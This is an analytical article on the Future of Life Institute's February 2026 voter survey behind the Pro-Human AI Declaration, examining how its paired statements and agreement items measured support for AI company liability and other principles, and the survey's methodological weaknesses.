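# The polling behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration: what it measured about AI guardrails and company liability

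## The declaration, its survey and the terms needed to read it

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a statement of 33 principles on how companies should build artificial intelligence and how governments should regulate them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released it on 4 March 2026 on behalf of a coalition of conservative, progressive and religious groups. Two weeks earlier, FLI had surveyed 1,004 likely US voters, and it cited the results at the launch as evidence that the principles are popular across the political spectrum. One of those results was that 72% of voters want AI companies to be legally responsible for the harms they cause.

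The coalition took shape at private meetings. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else would be there. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had invited them. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is dated 26-28 January. FLI wrote the preamble, according to its event page, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The principles came out of several in-person workshops.

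FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate interests had come to dominate earlier conferences. In 2017, by contrast, the institute's Asilomar principles for AI research won the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and representatives of Google, Intel and Apple. In New Orleans, 94% of those present approved even the least popular position in the declaration. Because the guests were selected this way, their near-unanimity is a poor guide to wider opinion. Javorsky made the same point when she said the organizers still had to try the principles on "real people".

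The list of endorsers is unusually broad. FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Individual endorsers included Steve Bannon, once chief strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also signed, though FLI at first mistakenly listed the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, which is a separate body.

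After the declaration's launch, the Future of Life Institute brought more than 650 people to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly. The campaigning group Ekō also opened a public petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, with a target of one million names.

### The principles on liability

The 33 principles fall under five themes: human control of AI (seven principles), concentration of power (six), the protection of children, families and relationships (seven), personal liberty (six) and the accountability of AI companies (seven). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a newspaper report from the day after the launch, incorrectly gives the total as 34.

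Three of the seven accountability principles deal directly with who pays, or goes to prison, when AI does harm.

- No liability shield. Whoever puts an AI system to use stays legally responsible for what they do with it. An insurer that lets software reject claims could not defend itself in court by replying that the software made the decision.
- Developer liability. Both the companies that build AI systems and those that deploy them are liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do, and for inadequate safety controls. Time limits for bringing a lawsuit should allow for harms that take years to appear.
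- Personal liability. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited AI systems aimed at children, or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

Two more principles support these. The first is that after an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. Otherwise, an injured person would have little evidence to bring to court. The second is that an AI system that does the work of a doctor, lawyer, therapist or financial adviser should meet the legal duties of those professions.

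These provisions are brief for a legal program. The principle on executives relies on some other law to prohibit certain systems for children, and it sets no threshold for "catastrophic". Under the declaration's terms, endorsers agree with "the spirit" of the principles, not necessarily their exact wording. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note to its signature, which appears in the endorser list below the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). The institute strongly supported the declaration's overall vision and added that some provisions on liability frameworks "will need elaboration".

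The standard of liability needs the most explanation. Under negligence, a company pays for a harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives advice on medicines, and the chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. Under negligence, the patient wins if a careful company would have run a test that this one skipped. Under strict liability, the company pays for the injury even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the patient has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm but not that anyone was careless.

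American lawyers often express reasonable care through a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If the dosing error has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in injuries, the expected loss is $500,000. A company is negligent if it skips a $200,000 test that would have caught the error. If the only adequate test costs $2 million, skipping it is not negligent, and injured patients recover nothing. Under strict liability, they recover in both cases. The choice between the two rules therefore decides whether the company or the victim bears the losses from accidents that were not worth preventing or that nobody could have foreseen.

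A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A legislature might provide, for example, that nobody can sue the maker of the medicine chatbot over a dosing error if the product passed an outside safety audit before its release. The company then knows in advance what it has to do. But if the company was careless about something the audit did not cover, a patient may lose a case that a jury would otherwise have decided in their favor. How much a safe harbor favors the company depends on its conditions, which can be demanding or minimal.

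The declaration does not settle which of these rules its supporters want, so a supporter of strict liability and a supporter of ordinary negligence law could both sign the developer principle. "Inadequate safety controls" reads like negligence, since a company would pay because its precautions fell short. "Defects" is compatible with either rule, because American courts commonly hold a manufacturer strictly liable when a product leaves the factory different from its design, but many apply a test much closer to negligence when the design itself is flawed.

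### The sponsor and its campaign

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures. Its critics include major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House who, Dawn reported, regard its work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China pull ahead.

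When the survey began, FLI was already paying for advertisements on the same subject. On 9 February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation at state and federal level. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a first investment of six to seven figures in each state. The announcement presented the campaign as a counterweight to political action committees through which technology companies oppose regulation. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, confirmed that FLI funds it. According to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026), FLI's share in North Carolina was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements meant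 to convince state lawmakers that time was running out. As a tax-exempt charity, FLI cannot campaign for candidates, so evidence of public demand is one of its stronger tools for influencing politicians.

FLI therefore had a stake in the answers. The campaign's launch announcement, ten days before the first interview, had already stated that regulating AI "enjoys massive bipartisan support", and a survey that found otherwise would have been awkward. Such an interest can affect which questions a sponsor asks, how it words them and which results it puts in a headline, but it does not show that any particular figure is wrong. FLI published the full questionnaire, with the overall result for each question, as *AI Principles* (2026), so readers can judge the wording for themselves.

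The advertisements can hardly have pushed the numbers up by much, since the five states hold about 9% of the US population and the campaign was ten days old.

### The February survey

FLI and the polling firm Tavern Research conducted the survey online on 19 and 20 February 2026, about three weeks after the New Orleans meeting. The 1,004 respondents came from web panels and were likely voters, meaning people whom a pollster expects to vote in the next election. The questions follow the declaration closely, often word for word. The survey tested how voters received principles that the coalition had already worked out, and respondents could not propose their own.

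A survey panel is a pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time. People join an opt-in panel by volunteering, for instance by registering on a survey website. For a probability-based panel, the organizers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, typically by mailing invitations to a random sample of home addresses. This panel can therefore include people who would never look for a survey website, whom an opt-in panel would miss. FLI's documents mention "web panels" but don't mention random selection.

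The people who respond to a poll never match the population exactly, whatever panel is used, so pollsters weight the results, counting some respondents more heavily than others. For example, if a sample of 1,000 has 400 men and 600 women but the electorate is 48% male, each man counts as 1.2 people (480 divided by 400) and each woman as about 0.87 (520 divided by 600). If 50% of the men and 70% of the women support a law, the raw result is 62% and the weighted result is about 60%.

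FLI weighted its sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. *Public opinion on being human in 2035* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, weighted by more traits, including religious affiliation, civic engagement and frequency of internet use. Internet use matters in a survey about AI because people who spend their days online may see the technology differently from people who don't. If they do, FLI's weights correct for an imbalance in internet use only to the extent that it correlates with age, education and the other traits on FLI's list.

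After some opening questions about the respondents and their politics, the survey put three kinds of question to them.

The first six were paired-statement questions, which show two opposing statements and ask which one the respondent agrees with more. Respondents could also answer "not sure". In one of FLI's pairs, Statement A was that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch, while Statement B was that AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter. Each statement made several claims over several sentences, so a person who agreed with half of A and half of B had to decide which half mattered more.

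Respondents then saw 34 agreement items. An agreement item is a single statement, shown without an opposing view, that respondents rate on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One read, "AI must not curtail individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association." Few people would probably reject that, and the question included no argument against it. There were 34 items for 33 principles because FLI asked twice, under different themes, whether companies must describe their systems honestly. The items mostly kept the declaration's wording, with small cuts. For example, the item on developer liability left out the clause about time limits for lawsuits.

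The survey ended with head-to-head choices. Respondents saw two of the 33 principles and picked the one they supported more, and FLI reported how often each principle won. These choices measure priority, so a principle can lose most of its contests and still have the support of nearly everyone who took part.

FLI summarized the survey in a few lines beside the principles on the declaration's web page. One of them, preserved in a copy at Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was that 72% "believe AI companies should be legally responsible for harms". That figure comes from the fifth of the six pairs, where the alternative was much more specific than a company simply escaping responsibility.

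## The question that produced the 72% figure

In Question 19 of the February survey, respondents chose between two statements about accountability for AI harms. Statement A, which reflects the declaration, won by 72% to 15%, and 13% were not sure. Each statement is four sentences long in the Future of Life Institute's published questionnaire.

Statement A opened with its main claim: "People and companies that build AI must be responsible for harms it causes." It then said that nobody may use AI as an excuse "to dodge blame or legal duty". The third sentence, which was more about regulation than lawsuits, said that clear safety standards, real oversight and honest reporting of failures were necessary. The last said that responsibility should be "even stronger" in high-stakes areas, but gave no examples of these.

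Statement B opened by saying that accountability should "focus on real negligence and fraud". Unlike Statement A, it gave a reason: sweeping liability and harsh penalties would make teams "afraid to ship" (release products) and push innovation elsewhere. The rest proposed simple standards, safe harbors for "good-faith builders" and "light and fast" oversight.

The two statements are more alike than the 72% to 15% split suggests. Both include safety standards and some oversight, and both would hold companies responsible for carelessness. The 15% who chose Statement B were therefore not endorsing immunity. A few of them may have preferred it, but the survey did not offer that option, and Statement B was the closest to it.

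### A careful company and an injured patient

Suppose the medicine chatbot described earlier makes a dosing error that puts a patient in hospital. The company took reasonable care, because the only test that would have caught the error cost far more than the expected loss. The poll question leaves open whether the company should pay the patient.

Read literally, Statement A makes a company liable for harm its AI caused, with no exception for companies that were careful. Statement B mentions "real negligence," so a respondent comparing the two may conclude that Statement A also covers accidents that weren't the company's fault. Some of the 72% probably had something like strict liability in mind.

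Other parts of Statement A fit that reading badly. If companies already had to pay for every harm in every field, it is hard to see how their responsibility could be "even stronger" where the stakes are high. The sentence makes more sense if ordinary products fall under a milder rule, perhaps negligence, and medical ones under a stricter rule. Also, when people call a driver responsible for a crash, they often mean that the driver was at fault. A respondent who uses the word that way could choose Statement A and still think that a chatbot's maker owes nothing if it was careful.

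Statement B does not settle the case either, because a "focus on" negligence does not quite rule out liability without it. Someone might want courts to concentrate on careless companies and still think a company should cover the hospital bill when its product injures a blameless patient.

The table sets out four rules that a voter might favor, with the result of each for the patient.

| Rule the voter favors | Company was careful | Company was careless | Closest statement |
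|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Company pays | Company pays | A |
| Negligence, no safe harbor | Patient bears the loss | Company pays | Neither: parts of both |
| Negligence with a safe harbor | Patient bears the loss | Company pays, unless it met the safe harbor's conditions | B |
| Immunity | Patient bears the loss | Patient bears the loss | Neither, though B is nearer |

The second row matters most because its rule is roughly the one American courts apply to most accidents. A voter who is content with that rule agrees with Statement B about negligence but not about safe harbors, which could protect a careless company. That voter may also want strong oversight, which only Statement A offers. Many such voters presumably chose Statement A.

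Nobody can tell from the 72% result how many of Statement A's supporters want strict liability. Suppose that 50% of voters want strict liability and another 22% want ordinary negligence law with tough inspections. If both groups choose Statement A, it gets 72%. If the shares are 10% and 62%, it still gets 72%. Half of voters would want a company held liable for harm even if it had taken care in the first case, but only 10% would in the second.

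Besides lacking a standard of care, Statement A mentions only those who build AI, whereas the declaration's principle on developer liability also covers those who deploy it, such as a hospital that installs the chatbot. It is also unclear when AI "causes" a harm. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, some people would blame the chatbot's maker and others only the swindler. "Responsible" could mean paying compensation, paying a fine or going to prison. Only Statement B mentions penalties, as something to avoid.

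The survey's respondents had much less information than the Project Liberty Institute, which had the whole declaration and still found that some of its liability provisions needed elaboration.

### From "responsible" to "legally responsible"

The phrase "legally responsible" comes from the Future of Life Institute's summary on the declaration's web page, not from the poll question.

The summary is a defensible paraphrase. Statement A mentions "legal duty" and Statement B mentions liability and negligence, so most respondents would have understood that the question was at least partly about the law. The summary does narrow "people and companies" to companies, a small change that leaves out, for instance, a volunteer programmer who gives a model away for free.

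Besides the 72%, 13% of respondents were unsure and 15% chose the alternative statement, which accepts liability for negligence and fraud. Readers who see the 72% without that alternative will naturally but wrongly assume that the other 28% think AI companies should not be legally responsible.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is more careful in its longer poll report, where it gives the 15% alongside the 72% and explains that the 15% preferred light oversight and safe harbors. But FLI still makes Statement B sound harsher than it was. It writes that these voters wanted accountability "only" for real negligence and fraud, while the question used the words "focus on".

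In the report's subheading, FLI writes that more than eight in ten voters want AI companies "held accountable for harms". That claim is harder to defend, because no question about liability reached 80%. The closest result was the 77% who agreed with a statement on criminal penalties for executives. The "eight in ten" figure probably comes from the sixth pair of statements, which compared two overall visions for AI. In that pair, 80% chose the declaration's side, but its statement lists accountability last, after human control, limits on concentrated power, the protection of children and families, and privacy.

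On the declaration's page, FLI describes the same 80% as a choice of "human control over speed". Both descriptions attribute the full 80% to one part of a long statement. For the pair on relationships, FLI similarly reports that 73% want children protected from manipulative AI, but the statement those respondents chose was also about friendship, faith, testing and labels.

Support for Statement A in the liability pair exceeds 80% only if undecided respondents are excluded, which raises it from 72% to 83% (72 out of 87). But FLI's subheading is about voters in general, and its report does not exclude the undecided from any other figure. The right figure to quote for liability is 72%, preferably with the 15% who chose Statement B and a brief description of both statements.

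The launch press release used neither figure. As evidence that the principles were popular, Hardin cited two agreement items, one on human control and one on the exploitation of children.

### The other five pairs

All six pairs followed the same plan, with the declaration's position as Statement A and a case for fewer restrictions as Statement B.

| Subject | Statement A, in brief | Statement B, in brief | A | B | Not sure |
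|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People decide what to delegate and can switch AI off | More independence for AI; hard control rules slow progress | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | No AI monopolies; share the benefits; the public guides big decisions | Top AI will concentrate because it is costly to build; do not punish size | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships | AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community; extra protection for children | Let people have AI tutors, coaches and companions if they want them | 73% | 15% | 11% |
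| Personal liberty | No legal rights for AI; strong data rights; no tricks or pressure | Innovation first; regulate only after clear harm | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Accountability (the liability pair) | Builders are responsible for harms; standards and real oversight | Focus on negligence and fraud; safe harbors and light oversight | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall vision | AI serves people, under human control, with accountable companies | Move fast, keep barriers low and liability narrow | 80% | 10% | 10% |

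Statement A got between 69% and 80% on every subject, from antitrust policy to chatbot companions, and Statement B got between 10% and 16%. Voters may favor caution about AI in each of these areas. Respondents may also have noticed after a pair or two that one statement always favored restraint and the other speed, and then chosen between restraint and speed in general, whatever the subject. The liability pair came fifth, after four pairs in which they could have noticed the pattern. To the extent that they answered this way, the 72% reflects their general view of the AI industry more than any opinion about lawsuits.

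The personal liberty pair somewhat supports this second explanation, because its two statements hardly conflict. Statement A covers data rights, manipulation and legal rights for machines, while Statement B is mostly about delaying regulation until somebody has shown clear harm. A person could consistently want the right to delete their data and want regulators to wait for evidence before making other rules. Yet the result, 73% to 13%, was almost the same as for pairs whose statements do conflict. It is also the only one of the six results that FLI left out of its poll report.

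The pair on concentration of power has a different flaw. Statement B begins by forecasting that the most advanced AI will end up in a few hands because it takes so much computing power, money and talent. Someone who believes the forecast but dislikes the outcome has to choose between a prediction they accept and a policy they want. Statement A had its lowest score on this pair and Statement B its highest, though the differences from the other pairs are small.

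FLI published only totals, not the individual responses that would help decide between the two explanations. If nearly the same people chose Statement A every time, the six results would look more like one attitude measured six times. If many people switched sides between subjects, each result would deserve more weight on its own.

The overall vision drew the largest majority, 80%, perhaps because its statements were the longest. A long list of commitments can appeal to voters who care about children even if they care little about monopolies. The 80% is therefore a fair sign of broad sympathy with the coalition, but it doesn't reliably show support for any single policy. Statement B's only mention of liability was that policy should keep it "narrow".

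### Trump voters and Harris voters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the declaration as a cause that unites left and right, so it matters how each side answered. FLI reported that 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose Statement A on the question about the overall vision. Statement B was chosen by 14% of Trump voters. FLI describes Harris voters' support for oversight and accountability as "slightly stronger". The 16-point gap is more than slight, but large majorities of both groups chose Statement A.

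FLI did not break down the results for the liability pair by vote or party. But it states in its report that the same pattern holds for all the principles it tested, and that there was no issue on which a majority of either group preferred fast development with minimal regulation.

Readers can use the published totals to check the second of these claims for the pairs. About 95% of the sample had voted in 2024, and half of those had voted for Trump, so Trump voters made up about 47.5% of all respondents. Even if everyone who chose Statement B in the liability pair (15% of the sample) was a Trump voter, they would make up only 32% of Trump voters, which is less than a majority. Statement B got no more than 16% in any pair, so the claim holds for all six.

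The totals also limit how divided the two sides can have been on liability. In the most lopsided case, everyone who supported Statement B or was undecided was a Trump voter. These respondents would account for 28 of the Trump voters' 47.5 points, leaving 19.5 for Statement A. Trump voters in the sample would then have preferred Statement A by 41% to 32%, so they leaned toward it however the answers were distributed, though possibly without a majority.

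The true split was probably much less extreme. If the 16-point gap from the overall vision also applied to this question, roughly 80% of Harris voters and 64% of Trump voters chose Statement A. This is a guess; crosstabs, which break results down by group, would show the actual split.

Such tables are feasible for a survey of this kind. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) contains 82 pages of results from the institute's June 2026 web-panel survey of 1,007 likely voters. It describes its methods in nearly the same words as FLI and breaks down the answers by party, 2024 vote, gender, race, education and age. FLI had the vote data, since it used them for the overall vision.

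### The case for and against the format

Paired statements have an advantage over asking only whether AI companies should be responsible for harms, since few people would say no to that. Here, respondents read an argument against broad liability before answering, including its possible harm to innovation. The format also avoids acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement, because they have to choose between two statements. Those without a view could choose "not sure", and about one in eight did.

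Statement B also presents a realistic opposing view. Worries that liability will scare off developers are common in debates about technology law, and safe harbors are a familiar legal device. The 72% chose Statement A even though some of the loaded words favor Statement B, which calls the liability it opposes "sweeping" and the penalties "harsh", and describes the people it would protect as acting in "good faith".

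Statement A was easier to agree with. Hardly anyone wants companies to dodge blame or be dishonest about their failures. Statement B relied on terms that many voters may never have heard, such as "safe harbors", and its last sentence called for light oversight. Voters persuaded by the argument about innovation might still have objected to that sentence.

The liability question is bundled. Each of its two statements makes at least four claims, but respondents must give one answer for all of them. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, discusses a simple version of this problem, the "double-barreled" question, in its guidance on wording. Someone who wants both a negligence rule and frequent government inspections agrees with the first sentence of Statement B and the third sentence of Statement A, but has no way to express that.

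FLI could have asked about the parts separately. It could have described a careful company whose chatbot injured a patient and asked who should bear the cost. It could also have asked whether passing an outside audit should protect a company from lawsuits, and how strict government oversight should be. Lawmakers could have used each answer when writing a bill.

The order of the statements raises a smaller doubt. According to the Pew Research Center, the order of the options in a question can influence how people respond, so pollsters often randomize it. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), which reports a voter survey that began on the same day as FLI's, includes an instruction to randomize the answers beside its question on whether the country is headed in the right direction. FLI's questionnaire has no such note, and it prints the declaration's side as Statement A in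 all six pairs. FLI may have rotated the statements without mentioning it. If it did not, any respondent who hurried through by clicking the first option each time was counted on the declaration's side in all six pairs.

The order of the statements cannot explain the whole result. Statement A led by 57 points, and to produce that lead from a tie, the order would have had to move 28 or 29 of every 100 respondents from Statement B to Statement A. An effect of a few points is more plausible, and it would be enough to mislead anyone who compares the 72% with a slightly higher or lower figure from another poll.

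## How voters rated and ranked the 33 principles

After the paired statements, respondents rated each principle separately, so the survey has individual results for some of the claims combined in the liability pair. More than seven in ten agreed that developers and deployers should be liable for certain failures, that AI must not shield anyone from liability, that some executives should face criminal penalties, and that independent safety standards should govern AI. Between 52% and 61% strongly agreed with each.

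The table covers all eight principles FLI asked about under the heading of company accountability. The last column gives the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which respondents preferred that principle.

| Principle, in brief | Strongly agree | Total agree | Not sure | Total disagree | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for some executives | 61% | 77% | 12% | 12% | 60% |
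| Honest claims about what AI can do | 63% | 76% | 13% | 11% | 50% |
| Possible to find out why AI caused harm and who is responsible | 64% | 75% | 14% | 11% | 52% |
| Developers and deployers liable | 52% | 73% | 16% | 11% | 54% |
| Independent safety standards | 54% | 72% | 16% | 12% | 46% |
| No undue influence over the rules | 59% | 72% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| AI is no liability shield | 54% | 71% | 16% | 13% | 44% |
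| AI doing professional work meets professional duties | 50% | 66% | 23% | 11% | 41% |

The item on developers and deployers is closest to the question of who should pay for an injury. It had the largest share of people who agreed only "somewhat" (21%), which may reflect reservations about how far liability should go. Respondents who chose Statement B in the liability pair because they wanted accountability for negligence and fraud could agree with two of the item's three grounds for liability: inadequate safety controls, which are close to negligence, and misrepresentation, which is close to fraud. The 73% is therefore good evidence that voters want companies to pay when they are at fault, but it is little evidence of what voters want when accidents happen despite reasonable care.

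Criminal penalties, the harshest of the eight measures, had the most support, at 77%. The item covers only two extreme cases: AI systems that are aimed at children and already illegal, and systems that cause catastrophic harm. Someone could support prosecuting an executive in either case and still oppose criminal charges over an ordinary product failure. Because the item combines the two cases, the result doesn't show how much support each had separately.

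The liability-shield item is harder to read than the rest. Respondents had to work out that AI "must not" do something that "prevents" people from being responsible. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that double negatives can confuse respondents. Slightly more respondents disagreed with this item than with the other seven, and some of the 13% who did may have meant the opposite. The item on professional duties has a different problem because it uses the term "fiduciary duties", meaning legal obligations to act in a client's interest. Nearly a quarter of respondents were unsure about it, but the share who disagreed was no higher than for most of the other items.

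### Choosing between two principles

Every comparison in the final, head-to-head question has one winner and one loser. If respondents make N comparisons, the principles appear 2N times and win N times:

average win rate = N ÷ 2N = 50%

If every principle appears equally often, the win rates should average 50%, and the 33 published rates average 49.9%. The average would be the same if voters supported all the principles or opposed them all, so a win rate below 50% doesn't show that voters opposed a principle.

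Human control of AI came first, winning 70% of its comparisons, and protecting children from exploitation came second with 69%. People's authority to override AI won 66%. A ban on stunting children's development and the right to control personal data each won 65%. The demand for democratic support for major decisions about AI was at the bottom with 30%.

The liability principles were spread across the middle of the ranking. Criminal penalties won 60%, the same as the off-switch, and developer liability won 54%, but the ban on liability shields won 44%. The principles on human control averaged 57%, those on protecting children, families and relationships 54%, and those on personal liberty 53%. The company accountability principles averaged 47%, and only those on concentrated power averaged less, at 37%.

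Principles with the same level of agreement can differ widely in priority. The principle against undue influence by AI companies and the one calling for independent safety standards each had the agreement of 72% of respondents, but the first won 33% of its comparisons and the second won 46%. Data rights and the principle that AI must be transparent, accountable and reliable each had 76% agreement, but data rights won 65% of its comparisons and the other principle won 45%. A voter may support both stopping companies from exploiting children and breaking up AI monopolies, yet choose protecting children every time the two are compared.

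Legislators can use the level of agreement to judge whether voters would object to a bill, but those with time for only one bill would learn more from the win rates.

The proposed prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, shows the same difference. It is the principle closest to FLI's best-known campaign, the 2023 letter calling for a pause. 69% of voters agreed that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. But only 45% agreed strongly, 24% were unsure, and the principle won 43% of its comparisons. The questionnaire did not define superintelligence, which may explain some of the uncertainty. Voters gave higher priority to practical controls, such as the power to override AI systems or switch them off.

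Small differences between win rates may be due to chance, but it is unclear how small, because FLI has not published how many comparisons each person made. If each person made one, a principle appeared only about 61 times (2 × 1,004 ÷ 33), and its win rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, not counting the effect of weighting. If each made ten, the margin would be about 4 points. With one comparison each, the difference between 54% for developer liability and 44% for the ban on liability shields could easily be due to chance. The gap between 70% for human control and 33% for avoiding monopolies is too large for chance to explain.

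### The principle that respondents rated twice

The poll included the item on honest claims about AI systems twice, apparently by accident. It appeared as question 27, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", and as question 53, under the heading on company accountability. Apart from the heading, the wording was identical.

Agreement fell from 83% to 76% between the two questions, and strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. The share who were unsure barely changed, from 14% to 13%. The same sample answered both questions, so a different mix of people cannot explain the drop.

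Strong disagreement rose in the same way across the survey.

| Heading | Questions | Average agreement | Average strong disagreement | Lowest and highest strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 21-27 | 79% | 2% | 1% and 4% |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 28-33 | 69% | 5% | 4% and 6% |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 34-40 | 75% | 8% | 6% and 9% |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 41-46 | 74% | 9% | 8% and 10% |
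| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 47-54 | 73% | 8% | 7% and 9% |

Mild disagreement stayed between 2% and 4% on average under every heading. If voters really disliked the later principles more, mild disagreement should have risen too. It is also hard to believe that 8% of likely voters strongly disagree that companies must not exploit children, while only 2% somewhat disagree.

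The questions asked beforehand may explain the difference. In October 2003, Pew Research Center found 45% support for legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples when it had just asked about same-sex marriage, and 37% when it had not. An earlier question can evidently shift responses as much as they shifted on the honesty item. Respondents may have seen honesty as a safety measure the first time and as a burden on companies the second. But this would explain only the honesty item, and strong disagreement was high on all 21 items from question 34 onward, which ranged from chatbot testing to religious freedom.

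Negative wording may have slightly increased strong disagreement. Someone who opposes AI restricting free speech might click "strongly disagree" to express that opposition, although the item itself prohibits such restrictions. Under the liberty heading, strong disagreement was 9% or 10% for the three items worded as prohibitions and 8% for the three worded positively. The honesty item is worded positively, so its drop must have another cause.

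Fatigue is a more obvious possible explanation. By question 53, respondents had read six pairs of long statements and rated 32 items. In *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, Neuert found lower data quality for questions at the end of a web questionnaire. *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects* found that people rating the tasks in a job gave lower average ratings to later tasks. But their ratings also became more alike, whereas FLI's respondents moved toward an extreme.

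Other research suggests fatigue is less important. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports on five surveys, with 15,159 respondents, that randomly placed questions early, in the middle or late. Placement generally had modest effects on data quality, in both directions. The polling company YouGov found that respondents passed attention checks more often when the checks came later. Fatigue should also build gradually, but in FLI's survey, strong disagreement jumped from 1% to 4% between questions 27 and 28 and from 4% to 9% between questions 33 and 34, both times at a new heading. It then stayed at about the same level for the last 21 items.

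Careless answering fits this pattern better. Suppose a small group stopped reading and chose the last option, "strongly disagree", for every item from question 34 onward. That group could be at most about 6% of the weighted sample, because only 6% strongly disagreed with one of those items. Without that 6%, agreement at question 53 would be 81% (76 out of 94) and strong disagreement 2%, close to the 83% and 1% at question 27.

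The layout may have encouraged this. In FLI's published questionnaire, the instructions appear above each of the first seven items but none of the others. Perhaps respondents saw the first seven one at a time and the rest in grids, where a person in a hurry can click straight down a column. FLI doesn't describe the layout, so this is a guess.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) also provides evidence against the explanation. It found that people who give bogus answers tend to approve of everything, so a group that disagreed with everything would be unusual. FLI could settle the matter by checking the individual responses to see whether the same people strongly disagreed each time.

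If some respondents disagreed carelessly, FLI's published scores for the accountability principles, which came last in the survey, are too low. Leaving out the same 6% would raise agreement with developer liability from 73% to 78% and with criminal penalties from 77% to 82%. The latter would almost match the published 83% for the off-switch, which respondents rated near the start. Agreement scores are therefore not a safe way to rank principles from different parts of the survey.

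### How much agreement the format adds

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, pushes the scores the other way, in the coalition's favor, because all 34 items stated the coalition's own principles.

Researchers can measure this tendency by giving half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, did this with true and false claims about presidential elections. For example, some people saw a statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others saw a statement that he had not. If everyone responded only to the content, the share accepting the first version would equal the share rejecting the second. On average, the first share was about 12 points higher on the online platform Lucid/Cint and about 5 points higher on a better-quality panel, Bovitz-Forthright.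 An earlier experiment on Lucid found a gap of about 15 points.

On Lucid/Cint, people who reported a postgraduate degree seemed the most prone to acquiescence. The researchers attributed this to inattentive and fraudulent answers because the pattern was absent on the better panel. It was weaker but still present among Lucid/Cint respondents who had passed every attention check. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that trap questions, which are meant to catch inattentive and fraudulent respondents, improved data quality only somewhat.

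It is unclear which of these estimates best fits FLI's survey, partly because FLI has not named the panels it used. Subtracting 15 points from every item is a severe test, because that estimate is the full gap between two opposite wordings, and a balanced question would probably fall between them. Developer liability would still have 58% support, the ban on liability shields 56% and criminal penalties 62%. The two least popular items would each have 51%. The comparison is rough, because people may agree more or less readily with a principle than with a factual claim about an election.

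Agreement among FLI's respondents ranged from 66% to 85%, and as many as a quarter chose "not sure" on abstract principles, such as the one on sharing AI's benefits broadly, so respondents were not simply agreeing with everything. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the scores by some points, but it is unlikely to have created the majorities.

It could have a larger effect on claims about how overwhelming the support is. To avoid the problem, Cruz and colleagues recommend offering a choice between opposing statements or, if a survey must use agreement items, randomly assigning people to positive and negative versions. FLI offered opposing statements in its six pairs but used neither method for its 34 items. It could, for example, have asked half the sample whether developers and deployers should *not* be liable for the same failures.

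In the liability pair, where respondents did see an opposing view, 72% chose the declaration's side, almost the same as the 73% for developer liability and the 71% for the ban on liability shields. The close match is mildly reassuring about the format, but it may be partly luck, because the questions differ in content as well as form and the two items came late in the survey.

### Errors and mixed measures in the published summaries

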